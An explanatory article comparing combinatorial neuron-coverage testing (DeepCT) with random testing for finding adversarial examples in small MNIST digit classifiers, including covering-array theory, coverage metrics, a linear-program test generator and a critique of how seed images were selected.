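# Combinatorial coverage versus random testing for finding adversarial examples in deep networks

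## What do random testing and combinatorial testing each promise?

Random testing and combinatorial testing both come from software engineering, and are ways to choose test inputs when a system has too many to try them all. In random testing, the tester draws each test independently from a fixed distribution. In combinatorial testing, the tester describes the system as a set of factors (settings, parameters, configuration options) and picks tests so that, for every small group of factors, every combination of values occurs at least once.

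Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, applied the combinatorial method to neural networks by treating neurons as factors. Their tool, DeepCT, found adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies, around images where 10,000 random tests per image had found none. The two methods perform much more similarly on ordinary software, and the reasons for this matter when interpreting the result on networks.

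### Classifiers, adversarial examples and local robustness

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, z. The most common activation function, and the one DeepCT assumes, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given input, a ReLU neuron is therefore either on (z > 0) or off. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

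The smaller of the two networks in the DeepCT experiments takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset as input and has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons. If each neuron is treated as either on or off, a single 64-neuron layer has 2^64 conceivable patterns, about 1.8 × 10^19, even though the network is tiny by modern standards.

Networks like this one classify nearly all ordinary test images correctly and still fail on near copies of them. Take a correctly classified image x, the seed input. An adversarial example is an input x′ close to x that the network assigns to a different class. "Close" needs a number, the perturbation budget d, and the usual yardstick here is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel. Ma and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set d = 0.15, so a test may lighten or darken every one of the 784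 pixels at the same time, each by at most 0.15. Writing C(x) for the class that the network assigns to x, they define the network as locally robust at x when

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d, C(x′) = C(x).

A single adversarial example refutes this statement, but no finite number of passed tests can establish it, because the budget allows a practically endless supply of further inputs. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) likewise note in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that failing to find an adversarial example against a defence does not show that none exists. So neither random nor combinatorial testing can certify a network. They can differ only in how likely they are to expose an existing failure and how much effort that takes.

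### Coverage criterion, test generator and oracle

Any claim that a testing method "works" rests on three components that people often run together.

A coverage criterion specifies which behaviours a test suite should exercise and measures how many it has exercised so far. For example, a criterion might require the tests to include every combination of values for each pair of settings. A test generator produces the tests using a method the criterion doesn't specify. The generator might be an algorithm that fills in a table, a random sampler, or a mathematical solver that searches for an input with the desired property. After the system runs on an input, an oracle determines whether the outcome is a failure.

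In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) separate coverage analysis from test generation. They state the assumption that links the two, that exercising more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to surface. A coverage-guided tool could find many errors even if this assumption is false, because its generator might be good at finding errors for reasons unrelated to coverage. An experiment that compares a coverage criterion and a powerful generator against a weak generator with no criterion changes both factors, so it cannot show which one mattered.

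Test oracles are hard to obtain in machine learning. Testers of conventional software compare each output with an expected value from the specification. Marijan and Gotlieb explain that a learned model has no such specification, because nobody wrote down the correct answer for every possible image, which is why people trained a model. One workaround, metamorphic testing, starts from an input whose output the tester already trusts and changes it in a way that should have a predictable effect. Local robustness can be tested this way. The tester knows the class of the seed input, and a change within the perturbation budget should not alter that class, so checking a test only requires running the network once and comparing two labels. The budget must be small enough that a person would still read the same digit. Random and combinatorial tests can both use this oracle, and it gives neither an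 advantage.

### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing is based on covering arrays. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a covering array as a table with one row per test and one column per factor, in which every possible combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one row. The number t is the array's strength. Testing at strength t is called t-way testing, or pairwise testing when t = 2.

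Four on/off factors have 16 possible settings. Five tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In columns A and B, test 1 gives (0, 0), tests 2 and 3 give (1, 1), test 4 gives (1, 0) and test 5 gives (0, 1), so all four combinations appear. The same is true of the other five pairs of columns, so five tests cover all 24 pair values. Five tests are enough because each one covers a value for all six pairs at once.

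The table guarantees coverage only of pairs. Columns A, B and C have eight possible combinations, and only five of them occur. If the system fails exactly when A is on and B and C are both off, these tests will pass and miss the fault. Covering every triple requires an array of strength 3, which needs at least eight rows for four on/off factors. In general, as Colbourn notes in a survey of the mathematics, an array of strength t for factors with v values each needs at least v^t rows, because any group of t factors has that many combinations.

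Adding factors requires comparatively few extra tests. Lawrence and colleagues report that, for fixed t, the minimum number of tests grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of factors. The exact minimum is known for pairs of on/off factors. Around 1970, Katona and, independently, Kleitman and Spencer proved that N tests can cover all pairs of k factors if and only if k is at most the binomial coefficient C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉). Nine tests can therefore cover up to C(8, 5) = 56 factors, and ten can cover up to C(9, 5) = 126.

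In the ten-test construction, the first test is all zeros, and each factor is on in a different set of five of the other nine tests. Any two of these sets share at least one test, since 5 + 5 is more than 9, and both factors are on in that test. Because the sets are the same size but not identical, each also contains a test that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed combinations. The first test gives the last combination, with both factors off. The five-test table above uses the same construction, with sets of three drawn from the four tests after the row of zeros.

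Beyond pairs, at strengths of 3 and above, Lawrence and colleagues list only a handful of known exact minimum array sizes, apart from trivial cases, and give upper and lower bounds for the rest. Practical tools build arrays that are somewhat larger than necessary, which is usually good enough.

### Why small combinations suffice for most software faults

Covering every pair or triple of settings is worthwhile only if typical faults depend on a few settings at once, so the case for combinatorial testing is empirical. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must hold together to trigger a fault. Suppose a microwave oven's control module fails when the power is on "High" and the timer reads 20 minutes. That failure needs two conditions, so any test suite that covers all pairs will catch it.

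They analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large distributed data system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and compared the results with earlier data from other kinds of software. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in medical devices recalled by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only three of the 109 usable cases needed more than two conditions to trigger the flaw, and none needed more than four. In the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Across everything they reviewed, most failures needed only one condition, and the number of failures fell quickly as the number of conditions required rose.

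Combinatorial testing can achieve high coverage with far fewer tests than exhaustive testing. Kuhn and colleagues consider a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, which would take 10^20 tests to cover exhaustively. Groups of four inputs have 48,450,000 possible value combinations, but each test covers 4,845 of them, so at least 10,000 tests are needed, and they estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. Covering all pairs requires at least 100 tests, and one tool produced a set of 180. If no fault involves more than four inputs, the 20,000 tests would find every fault that exhaustive testing would.

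Much depends on that condition, and the evidence for it has gaps. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 233 lacked the detail needed to count conditions. Some browser and server reports were so vague that the analysts had to guess which circumstances were essential, and they chose the higher count. Failure databases also contain only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needs nine simultaneous conditions would appear rarely in use and be hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to be recorded. The share of faults that pairwise testing can detect also varies widely. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives a range of 50 to 97% across investigations. In one case reviewed by Kuhn and colleagues, the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, all-pairs testing detected over 80% of the correctness and convergence bugs but only about half of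 those in the engine and the interfaces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this work took place, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect. An older NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data from the first handful of studies as "certainly not conclusive". In the later *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn still knew of no reported failure that needed more than six variables to trigger it.

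In the original paper, Kuhn and colleagues expected the approach to work when variables have a small set of discrete values. For continuous variables, such as pixels and neuron outputs, the tester first has to divide the range into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. There is also no recall database for neural networks, so the hypothesis that their failures depend on a few neurons at a time would need separate evidence.

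### How well random tests do the same job

The interaction rule supports using any method that tests small combinations thoroughly. Random testing also covers these combinations, so the remaining question is how much slower it is.

In random testing, if a share p of the distribution leads to failure, N independent tests hit at least one failing input with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the tester can set all factors freely and sets each on/off factor by a fair coin flip. A fault that needs t of these factors to take particular values then has p = 2^−t. That is one test in four for a two-factor fault and one in eight for a three-factor fault, so random testing usually finds such faults quickly.

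The first hidden layer of the small DeepCT network has 64 neurons. We treat each as an on/off factor and assume for now that the tester can set it freely. The 64 factors form 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, each with four combinations, so there are 8,064 pair values to cover. By the theorem of Katona and of Kleitman and Spencer, nine tests can cover every pair value for at most 56 factors and ten tests for at most 126, so the smallest covering array for 64 factors has exactly ten tests.

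In a random suite, a coin flip sets each factor in each test. A given pair value has a 1/4 chance of occurring in any one test and a 0.75^N chance of being absent from all N tests, so the expected number of missing pair values is 8,064 × 0.75^N. After ten tests, about 454 are expected to be missing, so the random suite already covers about 94% of what the perfect table covers. The expected number falls to 1.08 after 31 tests and 0.81 after 32, but an expectation below one doesn't guarantee full coverage. It takes 48 tests to be at least 99% sure that nothing is missing.

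The choice is between ten designed tests and 32 to 48 random ones. The designed suite is clearly better if each test means assembling hardware or running a simulation overnight, but if a test takes a millisecond, the time saved hardly justifies the software that builds the table. Ma and colleagues describe combinatorial testing as a remedy for tests that take a lot of time or resources to run, and running a small image classifier once takes very little of either.

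Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, proved several theorems about this contest. When no constraints link the factors, they found, random testing gets better as the number of factors increases and converges to the effectiveness of combinatorial testing. That may sound backwards, since more factors mean more combinations to cover. The explanation is that a covering array gets longer as factors multiply, while the chance of hitting one particular pair value in a single random test stays at 1/4. A random suite of the same length as the array therefore has more and more attempts at the same target. With the minimum sizes from the theorem on pairs, the arithmetic runs as follows:

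| Freely set on/off factors | Tests in the smallest 2-way covering array | Chance that equally many random tests hit a given two-factor fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 76% |
| 64 | 10 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 98% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 99.7% |

The covering array scores 100% in every row, but random testing nearly matches it by the last one. Arcuri and Briand add that generating the array takes considerable computation once a system has hundreds or thousands of features, so random testing may be more effective in large systems for the same total effort. They also point out that random tests, unlike designed ones, let a tester whose budget runs out still state the probability of catching a fault of any order. For example, 32 coin-flip tests have a 98.6% probability of hitting a given three-factor fault. A pairwise array provides no such guarantee for triples, as the five-test table showed.

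The gap widens when factors have many values. In the example with 20 inputs of ten values each, a random test has a 1% chance of containing a given pair of values. The 180 tests of a pairwise suite catch every two-input fault, whereas 180 random tests have about an 84% chance of catching any given two-input fault, and 981 random tests are needed to bring the expected number of missing pairs below one. Experiments have found differences of similar size. In *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing*, Nie and colleagues (2015) measured how well each method hits the exact combination of values that causes a failure. When the strength of the covering array matched the number of factors in that combination, the methods normally differed by only 10 to 30%. Adaptive random testing, which is designed to make the tests as different from one another as possible, could do much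 better than plain random testing, but how much better depended on the implementation.

Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing*, compared the three methods on nine real programs and varied how much the tester knew about each program's parameters and constraints. Combinatorial testing was the best method overall and did at least as well as each of the other two in 98% of the scenarios. The differences were significant mainly where failures were rare, as the formula for random testing would suggest, since random sampling performs poorly when p is small.

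Constraints can make p small even for a fault that involves a single factor. Arcuri and Briand proved that when some combinations of features are not allowed, random testing can do arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing. For example, a program might have an option that can be switched on only when 20 other on/off options are all on. Those 20 have 2^20 possible settings when the option is off, but only one when it is on. A tester who samples uniformly from the valid configurations will therefore see the option switched on about once in a million tests, while a covering array must include it in at least one row. Each additional prerequisite roughly halves the random tester's chances. Combinatorial testing has this advantage only if the tester knows the constraints. When that information was missing for a heavily constrained program, Wu and colleagues found that a large random suite did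 as well as the designed ones and took much less work to generate.

A tester cannot set neurons independently, so they are not free factors. When testing local robustness, the tester sets pixels within 0.15 of a seed input, and the network's weights then determine which neurons activate. Some pairs of neurons may never take a certain combination of states within that budget, and others may take it only in a region so small that random noise almost never enters it. The figure of 32 coin-flip tests therefore does not carry over to such a system. The figure of ten does not either, because a tester can easily write down a row of 64 zeros and ones but must then search for an image that makes the network produce it.

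## How are combinations of neurons turned into tests?

DeepCT lists the combinations of neuron states that have not yet occurred near a seed input, picks one, and searches for an image that produces it. It does not use a covering array because a tester cannot set neuron states directly.

### On/off states within a single layer

Ma and colleagues record only whether each neuron is on or off, with zero as the cutoff. Dividing the neuron's output into more intervals would record more detail, but the number of combinations would rise quickly. With five intervals per neuron, each pair would have 25 combinations instead of four. Zero is a natural cutoff because a ReLU neuron changes its behaviour there.

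The cut discards how strongly a neuron responds, so outputs of 0.01 and 10 both count as "on". Two images can switch on the same neurons throughout the network and still receive different classes, because the output scores that decide the class keep changing with the pixels while the on/off pattern stays the same. A test suite that produced every possible pattern of the whole network could therefore still miss an adversarial example.

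DeepCT combines neurons only with others in the same layer. In *DeepCT*, the 2019 conference version of the study, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues compare this to a computed tomography scan, which images the body slice by slice, and give two reasons for it. First, layers work at different scales, so it makes sense to examine each one separately. In an image classifier, early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. Second, neurons in the same layer aren't connected to one another, but each neuron in the next layer adds up their outputs, so they jointly determine what happens there. Earlier coverage criteria measured one neuron at a time and did not capture this joint effect.

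Combining only neurons in the same layer also reduces the number of pairs to test. The smaller DeepCT network has 160 hidden neurons, which form 12,720 pairs if any two can be combined but only 4,528 if both must be in the same layer.

Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, objects that DeepCT ignores the relationships between layers, and proposes using triplets of two neurons from one layer and one from the next. The tests must produce all four on/off combinations of every pair within each triplet. This captures both the interaction between the two neurons in the same layer and the effect of each on the neuron in the next layer, but it makes the list of combinations much longer.

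### Sparse coverage, dense coverage and (p,t)-completeness

A layer of n neurons contains C(n, t) groups of t neurons, and each group has 2^t activation configurations, the on/off patterns that its neurons can form. Let c(g) be the number of configurations of group g that have occurred in at least one test. Ma and colleagues define three measures of how thoroughly a test suite has exercised the layer:

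sparse coverage = (number of groups with c(g) = 2^t) / C(n, t)

dense coverage = (sum of c(g) over all groups) / (2^t × C(n, t))

(p,t)-completeness = (number of groups with c(g) / 2^t ≥ p) / C(n, t)

Sparse coverage counts a group of neurons only when all of its configurations have occurred, while dense coverage counts each configuration separately. (p,t)-completeness counts a group once at least a fraction p of its configurations have occurred. The tester chooses p, and setting p = 1 gives sparse coverage. The tester pools the groups from all layers to get a figure for the whole network.

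Ma and colleagues illustrate the measures with a layer of four neurons and four tests:

| Test | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four neurons form six pairs. Neurons n1 and n3 have the same state in every test, so this pair takes only the configurations (0, 0) and (1, 1). The same is true of n2 and n4. The other four pairs take all four configurations. Sparse coverage is therefore 4/6, which the paper gives as 66.6%. The tests produce 20 of the 24 configurations, so dense coverage is 83.3%. Every pair takes at least half of its configurations, so (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100%.

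Suppose a fifth test sets n1 and n2 to 0 and n3 and n4 to 1. It adds the configuration (0, 1) to both incomplete pairs, and dense coverage rises to 22/24, or 91.7%. Sparse coverage stays at 66.6% because both pairs still lack (1, 0). A sixth test with the opposite states completes both pairs and raises sparse coverage to 100%.

For pairs, a simple equation links the measures. Any test gives each pair at least one configuration, so

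dense coverage = (1 + (0.5, 2)-completeness + (0.75, 2)-completeness + sparse coverage) / 4.

In the four-test example, this gives (1 + 1 + 0.667 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.833. Any single image scores 25% on dense coverage and 0% on sparse coverage, so a dense coverage of 30 or 40% is not far above the minimum.

### How many combinations there are to cover

Each missing activation configuration is a target for the test generator. For combinations of t neurons, the total number of targets in a network is 2^t times the sum of C(n, t) over its hidden layers, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. Ma and colleagues tested pairs (t = 2) on two networks. The smaller has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, which contain 2,016, 496 and 2,016 pairs, for a total of 4,528 pairs and 18,112 targets. The larger has layers of 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84 neurons, which contain 10,710 pairs and 42,840 targets.

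Larger groups of neurons raise these numbers steeply:

| Neurons per group (t) | Targets, 64-32-64 network | Targets, 84-42-64-42-84 network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,112 | 42,840 |
| 3 | 706,304 | 2,041,536 |
| 4 | 20,907,392 | 75,491,808 |

Evidence from ordinary software suggested testing groups of up to four to six factors. But on the smaller network, groups of four neurons produce more than 1,000 times as many targets as pairs. Ma and colleagues left the effect of group size, t, to future work.

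The number of targets also grows quickly with layer width. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the number of neuron pairs and multiplies the number of groups of t neurons by about 2^t. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,998,000 pair configurations, and a layer of 10,000 has almost 200 million.

On the smaller network, one image covers 4,528 of the 18,112 targets, one for each pair. DeepCT still needs thousands of tests, partly because of how it generates each one.

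### The test-generation loop

DeepCT starts from a set of correctly classified seed inputs and a chosen group size t. The procedure has 14 lines, which amount to the following steps:

1. Create two empty test suites, one for passed tests and one for adversarial examples, and a table that records which activation configurations have occurred (lines 1 and 2).
2. Take a seed input and open an empty working set of tests for it (lines 3 and 4).
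3. Take a layer, beginning with the first. Update the table with the tests in the working set, then list the configurations that are still missing in this layer (lines 5 to 7).
4. As long as the list is not empty, pick one target from it at random (lines 8 and 9).
5. Call the test generator, which tries to alter the seed input so that the chosen neurons take the target states (line 10).
6. Run the network on the new test, find out which missing configurations it produces, and strike them off the list (lines 11 and 12).
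7. Compare the predicted class with that of the seed input and file the test in the matching suite (line 13). Then return to step 4, and move to the next layer once the list is empty.

After the last layer of the last seed input, line 14 returns both suites.

An image that DeepCT made for a pair of neurons in the first layer also puts every pair in the second and third layers into some configuration. DeepCT counts those configurations as covered in step 3, before it lists new targets, so it does not search for them again. The number of new tests for a layer therefore depends on what the tests for earlier layers happened to cover.

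DeepCT chooses a target because that target is missing from the table, and checks for a misclassification only after it has the image. Nothing in steps 3 to 5 steers the search toward a wrong class, so any adversarial examples are by-products of moving neurons into new states.

The two versions of the study differ at step 6. In the 2018 preprint, DeepCT also removes the chosen target from its list after one attempt, even if the generator failed to reach it. In the 2019 version, it removes only configurations that have occurred, and a time budget ends the loop. DeepCT therefore tries a target that no image can reach only once in the 2018 version, but may draw it repeatedly in the 2019 version until time runs out. Both versions report the same figures, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

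Picking the next target at random is also crude. It would be smarter to search for tests that cover many missing configurations at once, as tools for building covering arrays do. Ma and colleagues expect that such strategies could reach high coverage with fewer tests.

### Finding an image with a linear program

The loop works with any test generator. Ma and colleagues suggest guided random sampling and other kinds of search as alternatives, but their experiments use a generator from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018). This generator solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Commercial solvers handle such problems efficiently, and DeepCT uses one of them, IBM's CPLEX.

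A ReLU network as a whole is not linear, because each neuron switches between two rules. The method gets around this by deciding in advance which rule each neuron follows. Let u be a neuron's weighted sum plus its constant, and let v be its output after the activation function. For each neuron, the program then contains one of two sets of constraints:

if the neuron is to be on: u ≥ 0 and v = u

if the neuron is to be off: u < 0 and v = 0

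Each u is a weighted sum of the previous layer's v values. Once every neuron has a prescribed state, these relationships are linear from the pixels to the last neuron in the program. Sun and colleagues get the prescribed states by running the network once on the seed input and noting which neurons are on. To reach a target, they reverse the constraint for the neuron that should change state.

Many images may satisfy the constraints, and the solver returns the one closest to the seed input. The L-infinity distance can be expressed in a linear program with one extra variable, ε. Two constraints per pixel keep the new value within ε of the old one, and the solver minimizes ε.

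A small network from the paper by Sun and colleagues shows the method at work. It has two inputs, a and b, and three neurons in its first hidden layer, which compute

n1: u = 4a + b

n2: u = −2b

n3: u = −a + b

The seed input a = 0.5, b = 0.3 gives sums of 2.3, −0.6 and −0.2 for n1, n2 and n3, so only n1 is on. If the missing configuration is "n1 and n3 both on", the program keeps the constraints 4a + b ≥ 0 for n1 and −2b < 0 for n2, and replaces −a + b < 0 with −a + b ≥ 0 for n3, so b must be at least as large as a. The smallest change that closes the gap of 0.2 moves each input by 0.1, to a = 0.4 and b = 0.4, so the solver returns ε = 0.1. The sum for n3 is then exactly 0, which still counts as off, so in practice the constraint has to require a value slightly above 0. The resulting change is still well within a perturbation budget of 0.15.

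Sun and colleagues measured the cost of these calls on small MNIST networks, averaging over 100 runs on a laptop. Their targets involve a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next, and the program includes everything up to the deeper of the two. For a network with hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, they report:

| Layer of the deeper neuron | Variables | Constraints | Seconds per call |
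|---|---|---|---|
| Second hidden | 862 | 3,290 | 0.49 |
| Third hidden | 917 | 3,400 | 0.71 |
| Fourth hidden | 991 | 3,548 | 0.75 |
| Fifth hidden | 1,089 | 3,744 | 0.82 |
| Output | 1,164 | 3,894 | 0.94 |

The 862 variables in the first row are consistent with the description above: 784 pixels, 76 neurons in the first hidden layer, one target neuron and ε. Each pixel adds four constraints, two for the distance and two to keep its value between 0 and 1, for a total of 3,136. Each of the 77 neurons adds two more. On networks this small, the image accounts for most of the program's variables and constraints, and choosing a target neuron in a deeper layer adds relatively few.

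Each call takes 0.5 to 0.9 seconds, but DeepCT makes many of them. Making one call for each of the 18,112 targets in the smaller network would take between 2.5 and 4.5 hours per seed input. That is an upper estimate, since a test can cover several missing configurations. Ma and colleagues used a cluster of 18-core machines and do not report running times.

The generator also explains why the suites can become so large. If the program holds every neuron in a layer at its seed state except for the chosen pair, each new image changes at most two neurons in that layer. Covering the case where both neurons differ from the seed then takes a separate image for each pair, or at least 2,016 images for 64 neurons. A covering array for 64 factors that can be set freely has ten rows. Ma and colleagues describe their encoding in one sentence, which does not specify how many of the other neurons they hold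 fixed. Each call seems to have covered few new targets, since the first layer of the smaller network took about 4,000 tests per seed input.

For targets in the first hidden layer, the program does not need to fix the states of the other neurons, because each weighted sum in that layer is a linear function of the pixels regardless of those states. Constraining only the two chosen neurons would leave the other 62 free to change, so each image might cover more combinations. For targets in deeper layers, the program must still fix the states of all neurons in earlier layers to remain linear.

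### Targets that no image can reach

Neurons in a layer all respond to the same pixels, so their states depend on one another and some configurations may be impossible. Suppose the inputs to the two-input network must lie between 0 and 1, like pixel values. Neuron n2 is on only if b is negative, so it is always off. Neuron n1 is off only if a and b are both 0, and n3 is then off as well. Only seven of the 12 configurations of the three pairs can occur, so no test suite can achieve more than 58% dense coverage. Sparse coverage is always 0% because no pair can show all four configurations.

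The perturbation budget rules out more configurations. Within 0.15 of the seed input (a = 0.5, b = 0.3), neuron n1 is always on and n2 is always off. Only n3 can change, so five of the 12 configurations are reachable.

A few neurons that never change state can cap sparse coverage for a whole layer. In a layer of 64 neurons, one such neuron makes 63 of the 2,016 pairs impossible to complete, or about 3%. Ten such neurons rule out 585 pairs, or 29%. Sekhon found this problem in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. After 550 guided tests, triplet coverage was only about 11.6%, because most inputs switched on all the neurons, so configurations with a neuron off rarely occurred. The average over three LeNet networks was 31%.

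DeepCT reached much higher sparse coverage, finishing at about 94% on the smaller network and 98% on the larger. The missing few per cent may include unreachable targets, but failed solver calls do not prove this. A program that has no solution, or whose smallest ε exceeds the budget, rules out only images that share the prescribed states of the other neurons. Another image within the budget, with different neurons on, might still reach the target. Trying every alternative pattern would settle the question, but 160 neurons have 2^160 patterns. Sun and colleagues note that methods that search over the patterns could handle only networks with a few hundred hidden neurons.

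Starting from a different image can help, because it changes the prescribed states. Sun and colleagues found that neuron pairs were harder to cover in deeper layers, and they recommend using a larger set of starting images there. A test of local robustness has less freedom to vary the starting image, because the images it generates must stay near one seed input.

Ma and colleagues also do not say whether a test counts toward coverage if its distance from the seed input exceeds 0.15. The solver minimises this distance, but they describe no upper limit on it. If tests beyond 0.15 count, the coverage percentages refer to a wider neighbourhood than the one in which they look for adversarial examples.

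Combinatorial testing of ordinary software also has to deal with forbidden combinations of settings, but testers can often list these from the documentation. A network's constraints follow from thousands of learned weights, and DeepCT finds them one at a time, through failed calls.

### Larger and more modern networks

The 2019 version introduces DeepCT with a diagram of a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, in which each neuron looks at a small patch of the layer before it. The experiments use only the two fully connected networks, with 160 and 316 hidden neurons. A linear program can also be used with convolutional layers, because a convolutional neuron also computes a weighted sum. Size is the more serious obstacle, because a larger network has more targets and each call to the solver takes more computation.

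Ma and colleagues report that ResNet-50, an image classifier to which other researchers had applied single-neuron criteria, has nearly 200 layers and 100,000 neurons. With 500 neurons in each of 200 layers, the network would have about 25 million pairs within layers and 100 million targets. Any uneven spread would give a higher total. At half a second each, 100 million solver calls would take about 19 months for a single seed input.

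Each solver call would also take more computation for larger images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. At four constraints per number, the program would need about 600,000 constraints for the input alone, compared with 3,136 for an MNIST digit. Ma and colleagues call the scalability of solvers such as CPLEX to real-world networks "still a big concern" and leave more scalable generators to future work. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) express the same doubt about solvers and consider DeepCT's effectiveness on large networks an open question. Guo and colleagues warn that combining neurons can require a lot of computation in large models.

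Keeping track of the combinations is the easier part. LeNet-5, the largest network in Sekhon's experiments, has 651,720 triplets, and updating their coverage took an average of 2.08 seconds per test. That is acceptable for a few hundred tests, but the updates for 10,000 tests would take almost six hours, even on a network this small.

Covering only some of the combinations reduces the work. Sun and colleagues tried this for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers by keeping only each neuron's ten strongest incoming connections. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples remained similar. This filter does not apply directly to DeepCT, because neurons within a layer have no connecting weights to rank. Sampling pairs at random would work for either method, but it would no longer guarantee that the tests cover every configuration of every pair.

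The other way is to replace the solver with gradient search, as Sun and colleagues did for larger image classifiers. Gradient search computes how small changes to the pixels would affect the network and repeatedly adjusts the image in a promising direction. On VGG16, a large classifier of everyday photographs, Sun and colleagues combined this search with a random sample of 2,000 targets, each involving sets of neurons instead of single ones. Sekhon also used gradients, raising the outputs of neurons that should be on and lowering those of neurons that should be off. The computation needed for a gradient step grows much more slowly with network size than that needed for a linear program. But the tester loses the solver's guarantee of finding the nearest solution for a given pattern, and learns even less from a failed search about whether the target is reachable.

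Gradient search also works for networks that the linear program cannot represent. Many modern language and image models use smooth activation functions, which are not made of straight pieces, and attention layers, which multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Fixing the on/off states in such a network does not make it linear. A tester could still set a threshold for each neuron and count the combinations, but would need a generator other than the linear program to produce the missing ones.

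## Which found more adversarial examples when the two were compared?

On both networks, DeepCT produced adversarial examples for all 50 seed inputs that Ma and colleagues gave to both methods, while random testing produced none. However, Ma and colleagues had chosen these seeds from a pool of images after running random testing on the pool and discarding every image where it succeeded.

### The two stages of the experiment

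Ma and colleagues used two pre-trained digit classifiers. The smaller has 55,082 parameters and classifies 97.63% of the MNIST test images correctly, and the larger has 79,454 parameters and classifies 97.51% correctly. For seed inputs, they randomly picked 1,000 test images that both networks classify correctly.

The first stage used random testing alone, with 10,000 tests per seed input and ten million per network. Each test changed every pixel of the seed by a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15. The tests found adversarial examples for 194 seeds on the smaller network and 178 on the larger. Of these, 106 seeds were the same on both networks, leaving 266 distinct seeds.

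If each network's fragile images were unrelated to the other's, about 35 seeds would appear in both groups by chance. The actual overlap is three times as large, so some images are easy to disturb whichever network classifies them. Ma and colleagues attribute this to distance from the decision boundary, where a network's answer changes from one class to another. Random noise can more easily push an image across the boundary if the image starts near it.

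In the second stage, Ma and colleagues removed all 266 seeds, randomly sampled 50 of the remaining 734, and ran DeepCT on them with pairs of neurons and a perturbation budget of 0.15. These are the results after DeepCT had worked through every hidden layer:

| Network | Method | Tests per seed input | Adversarial ratio | Seeds with an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-32-64 | Random testing | 10,000 | 0.00% | 0 of 50 |
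| 64-32-64 | DeepCT | 8,032 | 9.91% | 50 of 50 |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | Random testing | 10,000 | 0.00% | 0 of 50 |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | DeepCT | 13,351 | 9.98% | 50 of 50 |

DeepCT found roughly 800 adversarial examples per seed on the smaller network and 1,330 on the larger, calculated by multiplying its average test counts over the 50 seeds by the adversarial ratios. Random testing found none with 500,000 tests per network on the same seeds. DeepCT used fewer tests than random testing on the smaller network and a third more on the larger, so the number of tests does not explain the difference.

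The 800 adversarial examples do not represent 800 separate weaknesses. DeepCT makes each test by looking for a small change to the same image, so many of its tests may cross the same stretch of decision boundary. One adversarial example is enough to refute local robustness at a seed, so a tester would also want to know how many tests DeepCT needs to find the first. Ma and colleagues do not report this number.

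### How the selection produced the 0.00%

The second stage used only 50 seeds on which random testing had already failed. Ma and colleagues appear to have reused the first-stage tests for the random-testing rows of the table, in which case those rows had to be 0.00%. Even 10,000 new tests per seed would probably have found little, since the seeds most sensitive to noise had already been excluded. The 0.00% therefore does not estimate how often random testing finds adversarial examples in general. In the first stage, which gives a better estimate, random testing succeeded on 19.4% of seeds for one network and 17.8% for the other.

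Ma and colleagues filtered out fragile seeds, where random noise often produces many adversarial examples, because they feared that including them would make the overall adversarial ratio look too high. This is sensible for measuring how DeepCT performs on difficult images. The filter also makes DeepCT's task harder, so its ratio on all 1,000 seeds might well exceed 10%. But comparing DeepCT with random testing requires a sample that neither method helped to choose.

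The filter removed a seed image if random testing had succeeded on either network. It therefore also removed 72 images on which random testing had failed on the smaller network but succeeded on the larger one, and 88 for which the reverse was true.

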